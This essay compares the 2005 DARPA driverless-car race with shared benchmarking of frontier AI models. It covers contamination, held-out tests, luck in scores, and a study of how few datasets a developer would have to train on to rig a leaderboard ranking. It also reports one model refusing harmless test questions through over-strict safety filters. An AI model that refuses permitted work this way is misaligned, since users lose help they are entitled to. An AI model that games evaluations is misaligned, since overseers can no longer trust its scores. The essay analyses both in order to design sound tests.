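# The 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge as a model for shared evaluation among AI developers

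## The 2005 race and the argument from it

The 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge was a 132-mile race for driverless vehicles through the desert near Primm, Nevada. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, organised it and offered $2 million to the team with the fastest vehicle. On 8 October 2005, 23 vehicles set off with nobody on board and no remote control. Five finished, and a team from Stanford University won the prize. In the first race, in March 2004, the best vehicle had covered about 7 miles.

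This quick change from failure to success made the race a model for later technology contests. It also suggests that the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems might progress faster, and share more of what they learn, if their systems all took one test under the same rules. How far the race supports that idea depends on what happened in it and on how people compare AI systems now.

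### Two races, nineteen months apart

In its defence legislation for 2001, the US Congress set the armed forces a goal of having a third of operational ground combat vehicles run without a crew by 2015. Congress had also allowed DARPA to pay cash prizes. According to DARPA's (2006) report to Congress on the second race, the agency decided in 2003 to use that power to speed up work on autonomous vehicles. It offered an inducement prize, which is money promised in advance to whoever meets a stated goal. Unlike a grant, which funds work before anyone knows the outcome, the prize is paid only if someone succeeds. DARPA also hoped to attract people who had never worked with the Defense Department.

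The first race offered $1 million to the fastest vehicle that could drive 142 miles, from Barstow, California, to Primm, in under ten hours. *DARPA Grand Challenge*, a journal article on the systems that monitored the event, describes how the agency cut more than 100 applications to 25 finalists and then, after trials, to the 15 vehicles that lined up on 13 March 2004. Sandstorm, a converted Humvee from Carnegie Mellon University, went furthest. It drove 7.4 miles, misjudged a switchback by six inches and got stuck when its outside tyres left the road, according to Carnegie Mellon's *No team finishes DARPA’s Grand Challenge, but look how far they’ve come*. Another vehicle crashed into a fence, one reversed after encountering sagebrush, and some never moved. The prize went unclaimed. The agency announced a second race the next day (DARPA, 2014) and later doubled the prize.

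Interest grew despite the result. By the deadline in February 2005 DARPA had 195 applications, against 106 for the first race, and 160 of them came from new teams. The desert route had room for at most 25 vehicles, partly because of the land-use permit, so the agency thinned the field in stages:

- 195 teams applied.
- 136 teams sent in a five-minute video of their vehicle at work.
- 118 teams received a site visit, at which two DARPA staff watched the vehicle make three runs over a course of about 200 metres with turns and obstacles.
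- 43 teams became semi-finalists, 40 of them after the visits in May and three more after a second round in August.
- 23 teams started the race, after a qualification event at the California Speedway from 28 September to 5 October.

At the Speedway, the vehicles drove a 2.5-mile circuit with a narrow gate, a steep hill, a parked-vehicle test and a 100-foot tunnel that blocked satellite navigation signals. Fewer than one in eight applicants qualified for the desert race. DARPA found that teams with high scores in the videos, site visits and Speedway trials also tended to do well in the race, and concluded that its selection process had worked.

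DARPA had published the task and the rules long in advance, but it gave each team the exact route only two hours before it started. The first vehicle left at 6:40 in the morning and the others followed at five-minute intervals. A DARPA crew drove behind each vehicle and could stop it by remote control. The route began on a dry lake bed and continued through cattle gates, tunnels and more than 50 turns of at least 90 degrees. Near the end it went down Beer Bottle Pass, which is steep and narrow, with a sheer drop on one side. Stanford's vehicle, Stanley, started second and overtook the leader near the 100-mile mark.

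A news report from that week, *Stanford takes first in off-road robot competition* (2005), lists the times of the five finishers.

| Place | Vehicle | Team | Type of team | Time (h:min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stanley | Stanford Racing Team | University, with corporate sponsors | 6:53 |
| 2 | Sandstorm | Red Team | University (Carnegie Mellon) | 7:04 |
| 3 | H1ghlander | Red Team Too | University (Carnegie Mellon) | 7:14 |
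| 4 | Kat-5 | Gray Team | Insurance company | 7:30 |
| 5 | TerraMax | Team TerraMax | Truck maker, with an avionics company and a university | 12:51 |

Four of the five beat the ten-hour limit. TerraMax, a very large military truck, had covered about 80 miles when DARPA halted it at sunset for the safety of the crew following it. It idled overnight and finished the next day, well over the limit.

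Sources disagree about Stanley's exact time. DARPA's report gives 6 hours, 53 minutes and 8 seconds. The trade magazine Vision Systems Design and *Computerized Car Is Champ* (Orenstein, 2005), an article in Stanford's own magazine, both give 6:53:58. The official figure is almost certainly right. Vision Systems Design also put Stanley's lead over the next vehicle at 11 minutes and 42 seconds, and the website Army Guide gives the runner-up's time as 7:04:50. Subtracting the lead from that time gives 6:53:08.

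The finishers were very different organisations. Carnegie Mellon's two vehicles had more than 100 people behind them, according to *Red Team*, a profile by the US public broadcaster PBS. Stanford had about 50, including staff from a Volkswagen research laboratory. PBS's *Meet the Teams* profiles list 32 people for TerraMax, and 12 people and a budget of $650,000 for the Gray Team. The Gray Insurance Company of Metairie, Louisiana, had no background in robotics a year before the race. "We were nobodies," its lead software developer said in PBS's *A Triumph for New Orleans*. Its vehicle finished 37 minutes behind Stanley.

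Most of the field did far worse. The sixth vehicle stopped after 81 miles, the median vehicle after 26, and the last after one. Even so, by DARPA's count, all but one of the 23 vehicles went farther than the best vehicle of 2004.

DARPA judged that the race had mainly tested software, since every vehicle that started was mechanically able to finish. That slightly overstates the case, because several dropped out with broken hardware. But Stanford's winning team had also treated the race as mainly a software problem. It took a commercial off-road car and concentrated on programs that could tell drivable ground from obstacles. Some of these were built with machine learning, in which a program improves by working through examples. Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally* named three areas where entrants had made advances: working out the vehicle's location, perceiving roads and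 obstacles, and planning a path at speed. All three are largely matters of computation, which makes a comparison with today's AI more plausible.

### How people compare AI models today

Frontier developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general AI models of their time. Their models write text and code, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, so no single measurement, like miles driven, can rank them. Testers instead use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A typical recent benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0 from the software company Cognition, has 132 programming tasks in real open-source projects. The grade depends on whether the person who maintains the project would accept the model's change, and an attempt that fails any essential check scores zero.

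Developers publish some of the results themselves. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the launch page for two versions of one model, has a section on performance and lists achievements from pre-release testing, including a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours. Such pages are informative, but the company selling the model chooses what to include.

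Outside testers supply the rest, usually as a leaderboard, a public ranking of entrants by score. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models from many developers, combines nine benchmarks into one index that gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. When the company released the fifth version of the index on 27 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 50. Opus 5.5 came first on three of the nine benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra on two, and four other models on one each.

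Leaderboard rankings change quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 thirteen days later, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks it first among 74 models, with 65 points. Testers also disagree on the order. On 6 October, Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, a rival leaderboard, ranked Gemini 4 Argon first with 68.9%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 63.1%. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis had GPT-6 Astra seven points ahead of Gemini. The two testers use different tasks and weights, so both rankings could be right.

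Scores also depend on how much is spent running the model. Users can set how much computation a model uses on a task, and Artificial Analysis measured Opus 5.5 at 35 points on its lowest setting and 58 on its highest, at about ten times the cost. That range is wider than the gap between Opus 5.5 and most of its competitors, so deciding which company has the better model requires first setting how much can be spent on each.

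Two further problems affect any benchmark. The first is contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and a model trained on the test questions will score higher than its ability warrants. Testers usually guard against this with a held-out test, whose material they keep from entrants either until the entrants have their scores or permanently. Cognition keeps its coding tasks private for this reason. Private questions or held-out answers account for 60% of the weight in the October version of the index, the first time they have made up a majority.

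Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve, because a question that every leading model answers correctly no longer distinguishes between them. One physics benchmark in the index began with 70 research-level problems, but Artificial Analysis now scores only 40, because seven frontier models had solved the other 30 on all five of their attempts. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which sets out the company's methods, lists 14 "legacy" evaluations next to the nine in current use. Some of the 14 are older versions of current benchmarks. Others, such as a set of problems from a 2025 mathematics competition for school students, have dropped out of the index altogether.

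These leaderboards resemble the race in that they already put rival models through the same tasks, but the tester picks the models, runs them and revises the ranking whenever a new one appears. In 2005 the teams applied to enter, accepted DARPA's rules and competed on the same day for a single prize. A common test, meaning one evaluation that several rival developers agree to take under the same rules, would be closer to the race.

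### The argument from analogy

DARPA was the first to draw a general lesson from the races, in a report to Congress that attributed the progress between the two to "the competitive environment created by the prize authority". By 2014 the agency was running three more contests on the same model, for radio communication, disaster-response robots and automated network defence, and expected them to set off new waves of research as the original had. DARPA's *Grand Challenge*, an entry in the agency's online history, credits the races with helping to create a research community for autonomous vehicles. In these accounts DARPA is assessing its own programme, and the report went to Congress, which had granted the prize authority. The anniversary article does acknowledge that the effects of the races are not "easy to quantify".

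Applied to AI, the lesson becomes an argument from analogy with four premises:

1. The race raised capability and openness.
2. Identifiable features of its design caused this.
3. A common test among AI developers could have those features.
4. The features would work the same way there.

If all four hold, a common test should raise capability and openness among frontier developers as well.

The first premise makes two claims, one about capability and one about openness, and each needs its own evidence. Capability means what the vehicles could do, and the distances they drove in 2004 and 2005 are direct evidence of it. Openness means how much of their methods the teams let others see. DARPA required a technical paper from every team and published the papers, but the longer distances in 2005 don't show whether teams shared more.

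The second premise is that four features of the race caused the vehicles to improve: a known task on a hidden course, required disclosure, a single prize and a neutral organiser. This causal claim is hard to establish. Nineteen months passed between the races, 35 of the teams that applied in 2005 had been through the process before, and the Stanford team had support from a car manufacturer's laboratory. Vehicles might have improved a good deal in that time without a second race, or with one run under quite different rules.

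The third premise is practical. Someone has to write the test, keep it secret and judge the results, and competing companies have to agree to take part. DARPA could set its terms because it owned the event and the prize money. Publishing a leaderboard does not by itself give an organisation that power over the frontier developers.

A common test could copy every feature of the race and still fail on the fourth premise, because the entrants would be different. The $2 million prize was about three times the Gray Team's entire budget. A sponsor could offer the same sum for a test of AI models, but the companies taking the test would also be selling those models, and their reasons to win, publish or withhold something might have little to do with the prize.

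The last three premises can also hold for one feature of the race and fail for another. If hidden test material carried over to AI but the single prize did not, the race would support a narrower common test. The following sections therefore examine the premises one feature at a time. They also consider whether faster progress among frontier developers would be desirable, which none of the four premises covers.

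## A known task, a hidden course and a single run

Teams in the 2005 race could prepare for desert driving in general, but had very little chance to prepare for the 132-mile course itself. AI testers try to create the same situation when they publish sample questions and keep the rest private. How well this works depends on how closely entrants can fit their systems to the test and how much of a single result is luck.

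### What teams knew, and when

DARPA discussed a draft of the rules with entrants at a conference in August 2004. The final rules capped a vehicle's weight at 20 tons and gave the dimensions of the smallest underpass. The agency also told teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could physically manage the whole course. That announcement helped persuade the Stanford team to treat the race as a software problem, according to *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006), the team's account of its vehicle.

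Teams could also practise on similar ground. Stanford tested on the 2004 course and in the Sonoran Desert. Its engineers recorded how a human driver slowed down on rough terrain, then set Stanley's speed control to match. DARPA also gave teams the waypoints, widths and speed limits of the 2.5-mile qualification route at the Speedway in advance, and each team could attempt the route several times.

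DARPA kept the race route secret. It closed the surrounding area to teams from 29 July 2005, and only in August told them roughly where the race would be, so that they could arrange travel. Knowing the 2004 route was little help because the second race, as Scientific American noted, went through a different part of the desert.

Two hours before its start, each team received a disc with a file of 2,935 waypoints, given by latitude and longitude, and a speed limit and corridor width for each stretch. The corridor was between 3 and 30 metres wide, and a vehicle that strayed far outside it risked disqualification. Because the file fixed the approximate path, no vehicle had to plan a route from start to finish. Thrun and colleagues describe the race as mainly a test of finding the road at high speed and avoiding obstacles.

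However, the file alone was not enough to drive by. In Beer Bottle Pass, Stanley drove an average of 66 centimetres to the right of the corridor's centre line, and its builders suspect that following the centre line would have been fatal in many places.

### Two hours with the route

Some teams used the two hours to plan the drive by hand, with topographic maps and aerial images. To prepare for such planning, Carnegie Mellon's team mapped about 50,000 square miles around the likely corridor for the 2004 race, according to its report *High Speed Navigation of Unrehearsed Terrain*. An automatic planner and human experts then used the map to produce a safe route.

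The university used human planners again in 2005. Gutierrez, Galatali and colleagues (2005), in *Preplanning for high performance autonomous traverse of desert terrain*, divide the work into refining the path, setting speeds, applying knowledge of the terrain and checking the result. They reasoned that human drivers slow down for bad ground they can see or already know about, and that robots could not yet do this without such planning. The team's later journal article, *A Robust Approach to High-Speed Navigation for Unrehearsed Desert Terrain*, credits the human planning with making the vehicles more reliable.

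Team Overbot (2005), a rival that reached the Speedway but not the desert, disagreed, arguing in a paper that August that manual preplanning was "not greatly helpful". It cited the 2004 race, in which Carnegie Mellon had planned by hand and its vehicle still crashed three times in eight miles. Six weeks after Overbot's paper, Carnegie Mellon's two vehicles came second and third with hand-checked routes. This result weakens the objection but doesn't settle it, because nobody ran the same vehicles on the same course without the plan.

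Stanley also relied on speed limits set in advance, either DARPA's own or the fastest safe speed for a turn. These limits determined its speed for 68.2% of the course, and it slowed in response to its sensors on the remaining 31.8%.

The rules allowed hand planning. Every team had the same file for the same two hours, and none could drive the road beforehand. Hand planning also suited DARPA's purpose, because the agency chose the route to resemble a military resupply mission, and the people sending out a real convoy would normally have a map and time to study it.

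But when people plan the route by hand, the result partly measures their work, and a team with more than 100 members can check more road in two hours than a team of 12. Teams were fitting their entries to the course, although the route file didn't show them the obstacles or the state of the ground that morning. The equivalent in AI would be to let a company's engineers read the exam questions two hours early and write notes for the model. That might be a fair test of the company's service, but it would be a poor test of the model alone. An organiser who wanted to measure only the vehicle would load the route at the start line.

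### Public, held-out and renewed tests

Each part of the 2005 contest has a rough counterpart in AI evaluation.

| Part of the contest | What entrants could do with it | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and the 2004 desert course | Practise the kind of task | Sample questions and old benchmarks |
| Speedway route | Practise the exact course over several runs | A public benchmark |
| Race route | Study it for two hours, drive it once | A held-out test that each entrant takes once |
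| New stretch of desert for 2005 | Reuse skills but not the route | A benchmark with new questions each round |

Many benchmarks combine public and held-out material. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, describes a benchmark of 544 questions that people find easy and AI models sometimes get wrong. Its makers published 112 questions to show others what the test is like and kept the other 432 private.

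A private question set gives weaker protection than a secret road if testers reuse it. The 2005 route was no longer secret once 23 vehicles had set off along it, so another race would have needed a new route. Testers often give the same private questions to one model after another. When they run a model on its developer's servers, the developer receives the questions, and only its policies keep them out of later training.

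Replacing the questions each time would solve this, but good questions are slow to make. Kelly and colleagues began with 315 groups of related questions. They dropped 64 because too few people could solve the original question, and another 115 after an audit for faults such as ambiguous wording and wrong reference answers, which left 136. The questions also soon became easy for the best model. In May and June 2026, the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong in four attempts. By November, the best model was answering 97.8% of the final set correctly on a single try.

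### How fitting to a test raises scores

Contamination needs no bad intent. It usually happens in a sequence like this:

1. Someone publishes the test questions, often with the answers.
2. Other people copy them into articles, discussions and collections of code.
3. A developer gathers text from the internet for training and picks up some of the copies.
4. Training adjusts the model to predict that text more accurately, answers included.
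5. A tester asks one of the questions, and the model reproduces the answer without having to work it out.

The tester sees a correct answer either way. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from "training on the test task", in which a developer trains on material that resembles the test but contains none of its questions. Stanford prepared this way by practicing in the desert, as DARPA wanted teams to do. Such preparation is harder to judge with AI, because the model does get better at that type of question, but a reader of the score may assume a much broader improvement.

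Repeated tuning against one test can raise scores even when no questions leak. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each of which would get 80% of all possible questions right. On a test of 500 questions, chance typically moves each version's score by about 1.8 points in either direction. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 83.3% on average, but that version would still average 80% on new questions. Versions from one company tend to make similar mistakes, so the real effect would be smaller. Publishing only the best of several scores inflates results in the same way.

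Something similar may have happened at the Speedway. By Thrun and colleagues' count, 11 of the 43 semi-finalists completed the course on the first run, 13 on the second, 18 on the third and 21 on the fourth. DARPA describes teams working more than 12 hours a day on repairs between runs, so a large part of the gain surely came from better vehicles, but some probably came from adjustment to one familiar circuit. The counts don't distinguish the two, which is a good reason to hold the final on a road nobody has seen.

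It isn't known how much contamination inflates the scores of today's leading models. Gordienko and colleagues point out that the models' training data is proprietary, so outsiders can't check what it contains. Researchers can test for contamination indirectly by writing new questions of the same type and difficulty and measuring how far the score drops. But a small drop is weak evidence of a leak. Kelly and colleagues wrote three variants of every original question in their exam, and all of the questions were new. Among the 12 best models, the rate of answering correctly four times out of four still differed by up to 4.5 points between originals and variants.

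Familiarity can also lower a score. In 8% of the wrong answers in the same study, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise, instead of reading the detail the researchers had changed.

### How many datasets it takes to change a ranking

Gordienko and colleagues ask how much of a benchmark a developer would have to train on to come first, if it wanted to cheat. They treat a benchmark made up of many datasets as an election in which each dataset is a voter that ranks the models. Training on a dataset is like bribing that voter to put one candidate at the top. The answer depends on how the benchmark combines the datasets' rankings into one.

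The simplest rule is to average the scores. Suppose that the leading model averages 75% over 57 subjects and a rival averages 70%, which puts the rival 285 points behind in total. If the rival scores 40% in each of its five worst subjects, its developer can gain 300 points by training it to score 100% in those five. That is enough to overtake the leader while ignoring the other 52 subjects.

The researchers did this calculation for every model on two public leaderboards. One used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, and the other used BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. The table shows how many datasets the median model would need.

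| Rule for combining datasets | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority: match or beat each rival on at least half the datasets | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate: average share of models matched or beaten | 44.5 | 22 |

Mean win rate is the most robust because a huge gain on one dataset counts for no more than a narrow win there, so the developer has to beat its rivals on almost every dataset. The drawback is that a model's score depends on which other models are in the comparison. Partly for that reason, HELM, a Stanford project that had used mean win rate, chose average scores for a new leaderboard in 2025.

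These figures describe the typical model on each leaderboard, and a model already near the top generally needs a smaller improvement to reach first place. When models are ranked by average score, 14% of the MMLU models could have taken first place by training on five subjects or fewer, although with only 22 models the margin of error runs from 0% to 32%. On BIG-Bench Hard the share was about 1%. The analysis also overstates how easy cheating is. It assumes that training on a dataset produces a perfect score on it and doesn't lower scores elsewhere, but leaked questions may help only partly and can make a model worse at other tasks.

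The paper also proves that finding the cheapest set of datasets to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently. This offers little protection in practice, because benchmarks are small enough that ordinary optimisation software can find the exact answer, as it did for the researchers.

Designers of a common test should consider cheating when they choose the scoring rule, and should keep as much of the test material private as possible. Averaging scores across nine benchmarks, as the Artificial Analysis index does, is easier to exploit than mean win rate, so the index's private questions are an important safeguard.

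### What the race result depended on

DARPA judged each vehicle by a single time over one course, with no scores to combine. This made the result harder to manipulate but more subject to chance. Stanley's lead of 11 minutes and 42 seconds was less than 3% of its total time. DARPA's speed limits also restricted how far a fast vehicle could pull ahead, since driving the course at those limits would have taken about six hours.

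There is good evidence that Stanley's win owed a lot to skill. It was the only vehicle to pass all 50 gates in each of its four runs at the Speedway. Its camera system also had a longer range than its lasers, which let it drive faster than 25 mph where the road ahead looked clear. Thrun and colleagues estimate that without this software Stanley would have finished in about 7 hours and 5 minutes, losing roughly its whole winning margin and possibly finishing behind Sandstorm.

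H1ghlander's race is the best evidence that luck affected the result. Carnegie Mellon had planned for it to win by half an hour while Sandstorm ran cautiously as insurance. H1ghlander started first, and team leader William "Red" Whittaker told Watzman, who covered the race for the university, that it was still ahead after five hours but clearly "off its pace, or wounded". By then Stanford thought Stanley was winning on time, because it had started five minutes after H1ghlander. H1ghlander lost power on the climb into the mountains and finished 21 minutes behind Stanley.

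Whittaker suspected the engine, but told the Duke Chronicle (2005) that the team would not know until the Monday. The cause remained unknown for 12 years. Robohub's *DARPA challenge mystery solved and how to handle Robocar failures* (2017) reports that the fault was in a small electronic controller for the fuel injectors. Pressing on the part made the engine lose power or stop. H1ghlander's earlier rollover may have damaged it.

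Stanley had bad luck too. Its laser data stalled 17 times, mostly between miles 22 and 35, and the delays put nonexistent obstacles on its map. It swerved significantly to avoid them four times and once drove briefly on the bank beside the road. Its builders say it was never in danger, but it lost time.

Whether an engine fault counts as noise depends on the purpose of the test. DARPA wanted complete vehicles that worked reliably, and by that standard the fault fairly counted against H1ghlander. The result is much weaker evidence of which university had written the better driving software.

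Kat-5, the Gray Team's vehicle, is puzzling in the opposite way. In the published table of Speedway results, it completed one of its four runs and passed 2, 14 and 15 of the 50 gates in the other three. Days later it drove all 132 miles of the race and came fourth. Desert Tortoise, another vehicle, completed three runs and passed 184 of 200 gates, then went off the road 14 miles into the race.

These cases fit poorly with DARPA's statement that performance in the two events was "highly correlated". The agency gave no figure. As a rough check, ranking the table's 23 starters by gates passed at the Speedway and by their place in the race gives a rank correlation of about 0.39, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Among the 18 vehicles that failed to finish, the correlation is about 0.07.

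DARPA's claim holds up much better for the strongest vehicles. The five that completed all four runs came first, second, third, fifth and seventh in the race. The calculation is also somewhat unfair to DARPA, because it ignores speed and leaves out the 20 vehicles that DARPA eliminated. Most of those did badly at the Speedway and would probably have done badly in the desert. The trials were a good way to pick out the strongest vehicles, but DARPA could learn very little from them about the order of the rest.

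The sources differ even on the basic counts. According to DARPA's report, 23 teams finished at least one run and five completed "all three". The table covers four runs, with 28 teams finishing at least one and five finishing all four. Thrun and colleagues also describe four runs, and their totals match the table. DARPA may have left out the last run or counted only the 23 teams it selected, all of which finished at least one run according to the table.

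Chance also affected DARPA's next race, in 2007. Carnegie Mellon's vehicle, Boss, did best in the qualifying trials and earned the first starting position, which was next to a giant television screen. Koshzow reports that the screen jammed Boss's satellite navigation, a problem the team had never met in testing.

### How much luck is in one result

Suppose that one vehicle is on average 10 minutes faster than another over the course, and that each vehicle's time varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 15 minutes. The gap between their times has a standard deviation of √(15² + 15²), or about 21 minutes. If the times are normally distributed, the faster vehicle wins about 68% of the time. Against three rivals that are each 10 minutes slower, it comes first only about 45% of the time.

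Each vehicle drove the course only once, so nobody knows how much its finishing time would have varied from run to run. Stanley's four times at the Speedway ranged from 9 minutes 12 seconds to 11 minutes 6 seconds, a standard deviation of nearly 9%. If times for the whole race varied by the same percentage, the standard deviation would be about 35 minutes. If every 2.5-mile stretch varied independently, fast and slow stretches would mostly cancel out, and it would be about 5 minutes. Fifteen minutes is a reasonable guess between the two.

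Repeating the race would make the result more reliable. If results were averaged over four races, the better of the two vehicles would come out ahead about 83% of the time, and over 12 races about 95%. Desert races are expensive, but Stanford could repeat its own tests much more cheaply. Its main measure of progress was the average distance between failures that forced a human to take over, which rose from about 1 mile in December 2004 to 20 miles in July 2005. No such failures occurred in the last 418 miles before the Speedway trials.

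Those distances are more informative than the win. If failures occur at a constant rate per mile, a vehicle that fails every 20 miles on average has about a one in 700 chance of completing 132 miles. The odds are far better for a vehicle that has driven 418 miles without a failure, but how much better is uncertain, because a vehicle with only a 39% chance of finishing the race would still drive that far without a failure one time in 20.

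Benchmarks have an advantage here because a test can contain hundreds of questions, but chance still affects the score. For a model that gets 80% of questions right, the standard error on a 500-question test is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The score would typically change by about this much with a different set of similar questions. The 95% margin of error is about 3.5 points either way.

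If two models' true scores differ by 2 points and their errors are independent, the better model scores higher about 79% of the time. Giving both models the same questions usually makes the comparison more reliable, because a hard set lowers both scores. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. A lead of one or two points on a benchmark of this size is therefore a little like Stanley's 11-minute lead, in that it more likely than not reflects a real difference but is far from proof of one.

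### One success and repeated success

Adding questions makes a score more precise, but it doesn't show whether a model would answer the same question correctly a second time. Language models generate words partly at random, so they can answer a question correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next. Kelly and colleagues designed their exam to measure this variation. They arranged the 544 questions into 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants, and collected six responses to each question from each of 18 models. They estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers in total.

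The top five models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try. By the stricter measure they averaged 85.8%.

| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

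Some of this drop is simple arithmetic. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, a 97.8% success rate would produce 16 correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time. The model did much better because its failures clustered on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it got right only sometimes. The two look the same in a single-try score, though a user might find it easier to plan around a consistent weakness than an occasional one.

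The stricter measure also widens the gaps between the models. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on 16 tries. But the top three models' scores on this measure have margins of error between 4 and 6 points, so the order of second and third place could easily be chance.

Opus 5.5 also lost 4.4 points because its safety filters blocked some harmless questions. Kelly and colleagues counted these refusals as failures because they thought a model should not refuse such basic tasks, the same judgement DARPA made about engines.

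The exam uses questions selected because some model had already got them wrong, so it overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Individual volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, below the single-try scores of the best models. The study has no equivalent figure for people answering 16 times in a row.

A common test could use this method cheaply. DARPA could hardly have sent each vehicle through the desert 16 times, but a tester can ask a model the same question as often as the budget allows.

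### Picking a winner when the answers are noisy

In some contests, the outcomes used for scoring are noisy. A forecaster who gives an event a 6% chance may be almost exactly right, yet will score badly if the event happens. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *WOMAC* that, because of this noise, weaker forecasters often win by luck when only first place counts, and good ones have a reason to misreport. In their simplest example, honest forecasts cluster together while the outcome usually falls far to one side. An entrant who shifts a forecast to the edge of the cluster can raise the chance of winning to nearly half, even though the shifted forecast is less accurate on average.

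Under their proposal, the Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd, the organiser takes each entrant in turn, finds the other entrants whose forecasts have best matched real outcomes, and averages their forecasts on each question. The entrant is scored on its distance from that average rather than from the actual outcome. Real events still determine who belongs to the accurate crowd, but a single freak outcome affects the result much less.

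The researchers tested this on two past forecasting contests, one with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions and the other with 304 forecasters and 58 questions. They repeatedly scored everyone on a random sample of the questions and checked how well the scores predicted accuracy on other questions. In both contests, the new scores predicted accuracy better than the standard ones, which supports the claim about luck. Old data can't show whether forecasters would report more honestly under the new rule, and the paper doesn't fully prove that they would.

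The method would suit a common test that asked AI models for forecasts, or one whose answer key was unreliable for other reasons. It would do little for a test with definite answers, such as programming tasks that either pass or fail. Luck in those tests comes from the choice of questions and the model's own inconsistency, which more questions and repeated tries reduce directly. Judging frontier models against their peers also carries a risk, because a model that was right when all the others were wrong would lose points for disagreeing with them.

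## Whether the race caused the capability gains

In 2005, 22 of the 23 vehicles went farther than the best one of 2004. Luck can't explain that, though it may have decided whether Stanley or Sandstorm won. DARPA credited the competition its prize had created, and told Congress that in 19 months teams had gone from completing 5% of the route to having four vehicles finish within the time limit.

Nobody can observe how far the vehicles would have got without a second race, but the evidence counts against several of the other explanations.

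### Other explanations for the gain

DARPA's comparison somewhat overstates the improvement because it compares the best vehicle of 2004 with the best four of 2005. Sandstorm left the road in 2004 because of a six-inch error, and it might have gone much farther on another day. The field also grew from 15 vehicles to 23, and the best of a larger group tends to be better even when the typical entrant is not. Still, one unlucky run and a bigger field can't explain why nearly every vehicle passed the old record.

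The second course may have been easier. It was ten miles shorter and crossed a different part of the desert, but it still had sharp turns and a mountain pass. DARPA's report has no measure of difficulty that covers both courses. Stanford's test record, which the report reprints, allows a better comparison because the team practised on the 2004 course. On 1 December 2004 Stanley drove the first 8.5 miles of it, farther than Sandstorm had managed. In July 2005 it attempted the whole course apart from the public roads and had six failures, each serious enough to have ended a race. Stanley therefore improved a great deal on the original course too, but three months before its win it still would not have finished a race there.

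Engineers also tend to do better at a second attempt, which may explain Carnegie Mellon's improvement, since it had raced Sandstorm in 2004. It cannot explain the performance of Stanford, whose team formed in July 2004, four months after the first race, or of the Gray Team, which was also new. Newcomers could still learn from other teams' failures, and Thrun and colleagues say that the performance of the 2004 leaders helped to shape their approach. DARPA deserves part of the credit for that learning, since it came from DARPA's first race.

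Better hardware explains little of the change. Stanley was a 2004 Volkswagen with six Pentium M computers in the boot. During the race, three ran the driving software, one recorded data and two were idle. The team decided against position sensors costing hundreds of thousands of dollars and dealt with the resulting errors in software. One rival, Team DAD, used a new rotating laser scanner with 64 sensors, but its vehicle stopped after 26 miles.

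Earlier research is a more serious rival explanation, and the public had paid for some of it. DARPA took the prize money from a budget line that had already funded unmanned ground vehicles. Its rules barred teams from charging expenses to a government contract, but let them use government-funded software and test ranges that were open to every team. Stanley's programs exchanged messages through a toolkit from Carnegie Mellon, Stanford's main competitor. However, most of this research existed by March 2004, when every vehicle failed. It helps to explain why teams could improve so quickly once they tried, but not why they did so in the 19 months after that failure.

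Sponsors' money arrived in those months. Stanford's main supporters were Volkswagen's research laboratory, the venture capital firm Mohr Davidow, Android and Red Bull, and Volkswagen researchers led the group that modified the car. These sponsors were backing a race entry, so the race probably had its effect partly through their money. The money would be a separate explanation only if they would have paid for the same work without the race.

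On this evidence, the race very probably made the gain happen sooner. Stanford's team said its goal was to finish the 2005 race within the allotted time, and it planned its work around the race date. Until late July 2005, it spent three weeks of each month on development and one week testing in the desert, with dated milestones, the last of which was an uninterrupted 200-mile run.

The evidence that the prize itself caused the gains is much weaker. DARPA spent about $7.8 million organising the contest, nearly four times what it paid the winner. That money paid for site visits, a test course and a race that attracted worldwide press coverage. A programme of research grants with the same deadline and final test might have produced similar vehicles, but DARPA did not run one for comparison.

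### How Stanley used its sensors

Every vehicle in the race had to tell drivable ground from obstacles early enough to react. Stanley did this mainly with lasers, in four steps:

1. Five lasers on the roof, each tilted at a different angle, scanned the ground ahead 75 times a second. Each scan measured 181 distances, half a degree apart.
2. The software estimated the car's position and tilt from satellite signals, motion sensors and wheel speeds. With that estimate it converted each distance into a point with a location and a height.
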